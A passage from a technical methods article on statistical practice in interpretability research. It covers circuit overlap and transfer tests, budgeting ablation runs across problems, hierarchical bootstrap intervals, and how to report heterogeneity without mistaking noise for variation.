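In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, circuits also worked almost as well on other frequency bands as on their own. Only one of the five models showed a significant advantage for circuits on their own band, of 1.9 points. But the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, and circuits for less common words were not consistently larger.

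### What the transfer test could detect

A failure to find different mechanisms is informative only if the test would have found them had they existed. To check whether their test could do so, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule required the model to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it, while the other required it to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorized in training.

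Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, Makou and colleagues ablated whole groups of components in these seven models. In six of them, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized rule, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the opposite. These six models therefore had two mechanisms that relied on different components.

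The full procedure found the difference in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on new prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of those sizes. When tested on the other rule's prompts, circuits chose correctly between the two rules' answers only 58% of the time.

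This control shows that the method can detect a complete separation in a small model built to have one, but not that it would detect a large pretrained model using a slightly different mixture of routes for less common words. For the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

The search also either kept or removed a connection at all token positions together, so two circuits could contain the same connection but use it in different places. When Makou and colleagues looked at positions separately, the pattern of importance differed slightly more between bands than between repeated searches. They did not test whether components carried different information for different bands, as Franco and colleagues found they did for different name orders in GPT-2 small. Bands with matching circuits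 could therefore still rely on different computations.

### Whether the studies disagree

Wu and colleagues concluded from two groups of subject–verb templates that GPT-2 small relies on different circuits for different templates. Makou and colleagues concluded that different circuits can be the same mechanism. Both conclusions could be right, because the studies changed different things. Makou and colleagues replaced common words with less common ones, which doesn't change a prompt's structure. Wu and colleagues changed the template, which can move the subject, add a clause or put another noun between subject and verb, so the model may need a different way to find the subject.

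The structural evidence is also stronger for templates than for word frequency. In Wu and colleagues' study, circuits from prompts in the same template group overlapped substantially, so an unstable search alone can't explain the near-zero overlap between groups. For word frequency, overlap within groups and overlap between groups differed by at most 0.03.

But low overlap alone doesn't show that a circuit will fail on the other condition's inputs. The next table includes another test by Makou and colleagues, who removed the ten unrelated words from the copying task without changing the rule.

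| Conditions compared | Overlap between conditions | Performance on own inputs | Performance on the other condition's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 88% accuracy | 86% accuracy |
| Copying with and without the ten unrelated words, Pythia-160M | 0.54 | 88% accuracy | 85% accuracy |
| Two trained rules, small transformers | 0.21 | 99.9% accuracy | 58% accuracy |

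The frequency circuits in Pythia-1.4B overlapped less than the circuits for the two versions of the copying task in Pythia-160M, but transferred about as well. The circuits for the two trained rules overlapped least and failed to transfer. The models, tasks and circuit sizes differ, so these numbers don't establish a general overlap threshold below which mechanisms must differ.

Wu and colleagues did not systematically test transfer between templates, but they do report one failure. When they used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model moved towards singular verbs instead. We can't tell from one case how common such failures are. Results from one model also may not apply to another. When Rai and colleagues automatically clustered name-completion prompts, the two name orders that separate cleanly in GPT-2 small fell into the same cluster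 in Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model. Passive sentences mostly formed their own cluster.

An experiment that varied both template and word frequency could settle much of this. Both groups studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-160M. An experimenter could take two templates whose circuits overlap little and two frequency bands, find several circuits for each of the four combinations, and test every circuit on all four sets of prompts. If circuits transfer between bands but not between templates, the two studies' findings are consistent. If they also transfer between templates, the low overlap that Wu and colleagues found is more likely to reflect interchangeable circuits.

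### Comparing two conditions

The same design works for any two conditions, A and B.

1. Search for a circuit several times within each condition, using new prompts each time and the same settings throughout.
2. Compare the overlap between circuits from the same condition with the overlap between circuits from different conditions.
3. Test every circuit on new prompts from both conditions.
4. If transfer fails, ablate the connections specific to each condition in the full model, and measure the damage on both.

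In the second step, each circuit belongs to several pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The experimenter can shuffle the condition labels among the circuits and recalculate the difference in overlap for every possible division. With three circuits per condition, there are only ten distinct divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. The minimum is 0.03 with four circuits per condition and 0.008 with five.

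The third step should keep only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the unanimous core by 22 to 85 percentage points, which could make almost any circuit appear to transfer.

Whether a circuit from A transfers to B depends on how well it scores on B's prompts compared with a circuit from B. Suppose circuits from A score 90% on A's prompts and 70% on B's. If circuits from B also score about 70% on B's prompts, then B is harder and the circuits from A have transferred. If circuits from B score 90% on B's prompts, the circuits from A have failed to transfer.

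If the circuit found on A fails on B but the circuit found on B works on A, the circuit from A is often too small. The search that found it may have dropped connections that matter little in A but are essential in B, even though the full model uses them in both. If a moderately larger circuit from A works on B, two separate mechanisms are unlikely.

The fourth step tests the working model instead of an isolated circuit. If A and B use different mechanisms, removing A's connections should damage A much more than B, and vice versa. The small transformers showed this pattern, called a double dissociation. Backup components can hide the damage, so failing to find a dissociation is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than finding one is for separate mechanisms. The two sets should contain similar numbers of connections, and random sets from the same layers should serve as controls.

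## Planning the sample and reporting the result

An experimenter with a fixed budget can run many problems a few times each or a few problems many times. The better choice depends on whether the study is meant to estimate the mean effect, the variation in the effect across problems, or the effect on each problem.

### Dividing the budget between problems and runs

Suppose a study has N problems and n run pairs per problem, where a run pair is one intact and one ablated run. The variance of the estimated mean effect is

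(τ² + σ²/n) / N,

where τ² is the heterogeneity and σ² is the sampling variance of the difference in score within one run pair. If the budget is B = Nn run pairs, this equals τ²/N + σ²/B. The second term is the same however the experimenter divides the budget, so adding problems always improves the estimate of the mean more than repeating old ones. The table shows four ways to spend 4,000 run pairs when τ² = 0.02 and σ² = 0.40.

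| Problems × run pairs | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of τ² | Standard error for one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 1 | 0.010 | Cannot be estimated | 0.63 |
| 1,000 × 4 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| 200 × 20 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| 40 × 100 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

With 40 problems, the standard error of the mean can't fall below √(0.02/40) = 0.022, however many runs the experimenter adds. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) reports the same limit in simulated neuroscience data. With ten animals, the chance of detecting an effect sometimes stayed far below 100% even with more measurements from each animal.

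An experimenter who wants to say which problems depend on a clause should instead run fewer problems, more times each. The standard error for one problem's effect is √(σ²/n), where n is the number of runs on that problem, so adding other problems doesn't reduce it, except through shrinkage.

The best design for estimating τ² is between these extremes. If the effects and errors are roughly normal, τ̂² is most precise when n is about σ²/τ², which is 20 here. At that n, sampling error and real variation contribute equally to the spread. The experimenter won't know τ² in advance but can estimate it roughly from a pilot study. Aarts and colleagues recommend at least 30 clusters (here, problems) for estimating how much an effect varies.

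With one run pair per problem, the measured effects in the example would have a variance of 0.42. The data can't show whether this is 0.02 of real variation and 0.40 of noise, or some other combination. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for benchmark scores. If a plan includes five runs of each task and the evaluator sees only one, the average may be exactly right, but a valid interval must stay wide because the other four runs might give different results.

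One paper proposes repeating a random subset of tasks. In its test on a coding benchmark, all 880 tasks were run once and 220 of them were run a second time. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals than choosing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The approach is less useful for measuring heterogeneity (τ²). With 3,200 problems run once and 800 of them run again, the standard error of τ² would be about 0.015, almost as large as τ² itself.

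A formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the number of problems needed to detect a mean effect δ. For 80% power at the 5% level, it becomes

N = 7.85 (τ² + σ²/n) / δ².

Detecting a mean effect of 0.05 takes 1,319 problems with one run pair each, 126 problems with 20 pairs each, or 76 problems with 100 pairs each. With 62 problems, no number of runs would be enough.

### When a new problem costs more than a run

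New problems may be expensive if someone has to write them, check their answers and prepare matched control edits. Let c be the cost of adding a problem, measured in run pairs. The best number of run pairs per problem for estimating the mean is then

n = √(c σ²/τ²).

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* gives an equivalent formula for trials in which each therapist treats several patients. If c is 5, the best n in the example is √(5 × 20) = 10 run pairs per problem. A budget equivalent to 4,000 run pairs then covers 266 problems, and the standard error is 0.015. With either one or 100 run pairs per problem, the standard error would be 0.025. Any n from 5 to 20 keeps it below 0.016, so a rough estimate of c is enough.

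If the study ablates K units on each problem and compares every ablation with the same baseline, the baseline should have about √K times as many runs as each ablation, or about six times as many for 40 tokens.

Neyman allocation, the classical rule, makes the number of runs for each problem proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that this can be less efficient than giving every problem the same number of runs when the standard deviations are estimated from a small pilot. For example, a problem that the model solves in all five pilot runs has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it would get no more runs.

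When no new problems are left, varying the replacement is usually better than repeating the same edit. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on a multiple-choice benchmark. The paper's plan therefore adds questions first, then new prompt wordings once the questions run out. In an ablation study, using several substitute names or paraphrases would average out differences between replacements as well as noise between runs.

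### The hierarchical bootstrap

A hierarchical bootstrap resamples at both levels of the data:

1. Draw N problems at random from the N in the study, allowing repeats.
2. For each problem drawn, draw n of its intact runs and n of its ablated runs, again allowing repeats. If the runs share seeds, draw them in pairs.
3. Calculate the mean effect.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

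Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, recommend that the resampling in a hierarchical bootstrap imitate repeating the experiment. This method is much safer than pooling every run as if it were a separate problem. When Aarts and colleagues simulated an effect that varied between clusters but averaged zero, pooling produced false positives in up to about 35% of studies, and a model that let only the baseline vary between clusters produced them in up to about 50%.

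However, the hierarchical bootstrap can make the interval too wide. The measured effects already contain sampling error, and redrawing the runs adds it again, so the variance of the resampled mean is about (τ² + 2σ²/n)/N. If τ² is zero, the standard error is √2 ≈ 1.41 times too large. Saravanan and colleagues found a factor of about 1.4 in simulated data whose clusters didn't differ. For the mean over a population, resampling whole problems with all their runs avoids counting the sampling error twice.

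The same double counting is more serious for heterogeneity. If the experimenter recalculates τ² in every resample, the results centre on τ² + σ²/n instead of τ², which in the 200-problem example means 0.04 instead of 0.02. The Q-profile method or a simulation from a fitted model gives a better interval for τ².

| Question | What to resample | Standard error with 200 problems × 20 run pairs |
|---|---|---|
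| What is the mean effect on these 200 problems? | Runs within each problem | 0.010 |
| What is the mean effect in the population they came from? | Whole problems with their runs | 0.014 |
| What is a cautious range for that population mean? | Problems, then runs | 0.017 |
| What is the effect on one particular problem? | That problem's runs | 0.14 |

The first question is the right one when only the listed problems matter, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public. When a study runs a random part of a fixed benchmark, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the heterogeneity term in the variance by the share of the benchmark left out. If the 200 problems came from a benchmark of 500, the standard error for the whole benchmark would be √((0.6 × 0.02 + 0.02)/200) = 0.013.

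Problems that share a template or a passage aren't independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole templates or passages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

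### When to resample the calibration data

Calibration data are the examples used to rank heads, calculate average activations or find a circuit. To support a claim that a selection method works, researchers should draw new calibration data and select the units again in each repetition. A claim about one head chosen in advance doesn't require new calibration data, unless the replacement value was calculated from such data.

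Mishra resampled both calibration seeds and test problems in the head-pruning comparison described earlier. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the 27.6-point gap had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across the five calibration samples. That variation alone gives an interval of about ±9 points, nearly as wide as the reported interval of 18.8 to 37.3, so testing more problems would hardly have narrowed the reported interval.

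A bootstrap of only five samples is unreliable. A t-interval from the same values would run from about 13 to 42. For the 7B version, which had only three calibration samples, a t-interval would run from about −54 to 52, so Mishra was right to call that result unresolved.

If every calibration sample is tested on the same problems, the data form a grid, with samples as rows and problems as columns. The experimenter should then resample rows and columns independently, a method that *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) analyses. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) notes that no exact bootstrap exists for such data, but that this method is usually only slightly too cautious.

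### What a report should contain

- The exact intervention and what replaced the ablated unit, with examples of edited prompts or the data behind an average activation.
- The score, the order of subtraction, the sampling temperature and how unusable answers counted.
- The number of problems N, the number of intact and ablated runs per problem, and how the problems were chosen.
- The intact accuracy on every problem, since it limits how large each effect can be.
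- The full distribution of effects, with an interval for each problem. A plot of all the problems in order of effect size can show both.
- τ² with its interval, and τ on the same scale as the effect.
- The control interventions, with their spread as well as their mean.
- How the reported units were selected, how many candidates there were, and whether the final estimates came from new data.
- Any unresolved results, labelled as such. A claim that an effect is negligible requires an interval that lies entirely within limits set in advance.

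Releasing the individual run scores lets readers recalculate everything else. A report of a null result also needs to state what the effect was compared with. Yang and colleagues say of their own tests that if an effect doesn't exceed that of a paraphrase control, the two are indistinguishable, which doesn't show that the effect is absent.

### A threshold for stable circuits

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum standard for studies that report a circuit: a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Their own circuits averaged 0.56. They ask researchers whose circuits fall short to add a caveat.

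Requiring the resampling is a good idea, because a single search doesn't show how much the circuit would change with new inputs. The threshold of 0.8 is harder to defend because the index depends heavily on circuit size. If two circuits each contain a random 90% of a model's connections, their expected index is about 0.82, so they would pass, whereas a very small circuit can fail because a single connection differs. A mean can also hide two distinct circuits. If half the resamples give one circuit, half give another, and the two have an index of 0.6, the mean is 0.8.

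Passing a stability test shows only that the search gives similar results on similar inputs. An estimator with the same bias every time can produce a stable but wrong circuit, and resampling prompts from one template can't show what would happen with another template. Failing is also ambiguous, since Makou and colleagues found circuits that overlapped little but worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the index gives every connection equal weight and could miss a stable core.

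The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide when to add a caveat, but not a reasonable test of whether a circuit is real. A report should give the mean overlap alongside the overlap expected by chance, the circuit sizes, the number of inputs, how often each connection appeared, and how well the resampled circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Two reports of the same data

Suppose an experimenter deletes a clause from 200 problems, with 20 run pairs for each. The measured effects have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The following paragraph misreports the spread:

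> The importance of the clause depended strongly on the problem (p < 0.001). The effect of deleting it ranged from a 75-point loss in accuracy to a 35-point gain. On 27 of the 200 problems the model was more accurate without the clause, so it must solve those problems in a different way. The mean loss was 20 points (95% interval 18 to 22, from 4,000 run pairs).

This one reports it well:

> Deleting the clause lowered accuracy from 74% to 54%, a mean effect of 0.20 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.23, computed by resampling the problems). The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.20, but about half of their variance is sampling error. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is 0.14 (0.11 to 0.17). Paraphrases that changed as many tokens had a mean effect of 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) and an estimated standard deviation of 0.05 (0 to 0.09). Two problems had intervals entirely below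 zero. When each was retested with 200 new run pairs, the effects were −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.06) and 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14). It is still unclear whether the clause does harm on any particular problem.

| First paragraph | Second paragraph | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the most extreme measured effects | Estimates the spread of true effects | The extremes include sampling error and move apart as the study adds problems |
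| Counts 27 problems on which the clause did harm | Reruns the two clearest cases | With normal true effects, only about 16 would be negative, and the data don't show which |
| Infers a different way of solving the problem | Offers no explanation | A negative effect doesn't identify a mechanism |
| Treats 4,000 run pairs as independent | Resamples problems | The interval is slightly too narrow here, but would be less than half the correct width with 40 problems × 100 run pairs |
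| Has no control | Gives the mean and spread for paraphrases | Any edit might produce varied effects |

The p-value in the first paragraph is correct, because the effects do vary, but the paragraph overstates how much they vary and how much is known about individual problems.

### Signs that noise is being presented as variation

A reader can often check a paper using only its average accuracies. If these are p̄₁ with the unit and p̄₀ without it, and the runs are independent, the average sampling variance is at most

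[ p̄₁(1 − p̄₁) + p̄₀(1 − p̄₀) ] / n.

In the example, the upper limit on the variance due to noise is (0.192 + 0.248)/20 = 0.022. The observed variance is 0.04, so at least 0.018 of it appears to be real variation across problems. If the observed variance in a paper is no larger than the limit for its data, noise could account for all of it.

Several other signs should make a reader suspicious:

- The paper gives one run per condition, or doesn't say how many there were.
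- The largest effects in both directions come from problems that the model solves about half the time.
- The evidence for variation is a range, a histogram of raw effects or a few striking examples, with no new runs of those examples.
- Nearly every token on one problem seems to matter, which may reflect a lucky baseline.
- The paper counts problems with significant effects but doesn't say how many chance would produce.
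- The unit "matters on problem A but not on problem B" because only one effect is significant. With standard errors of 0.14, an effect of 0.30 is significant and an effect of 0.10 is not, but the difference between them is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20.
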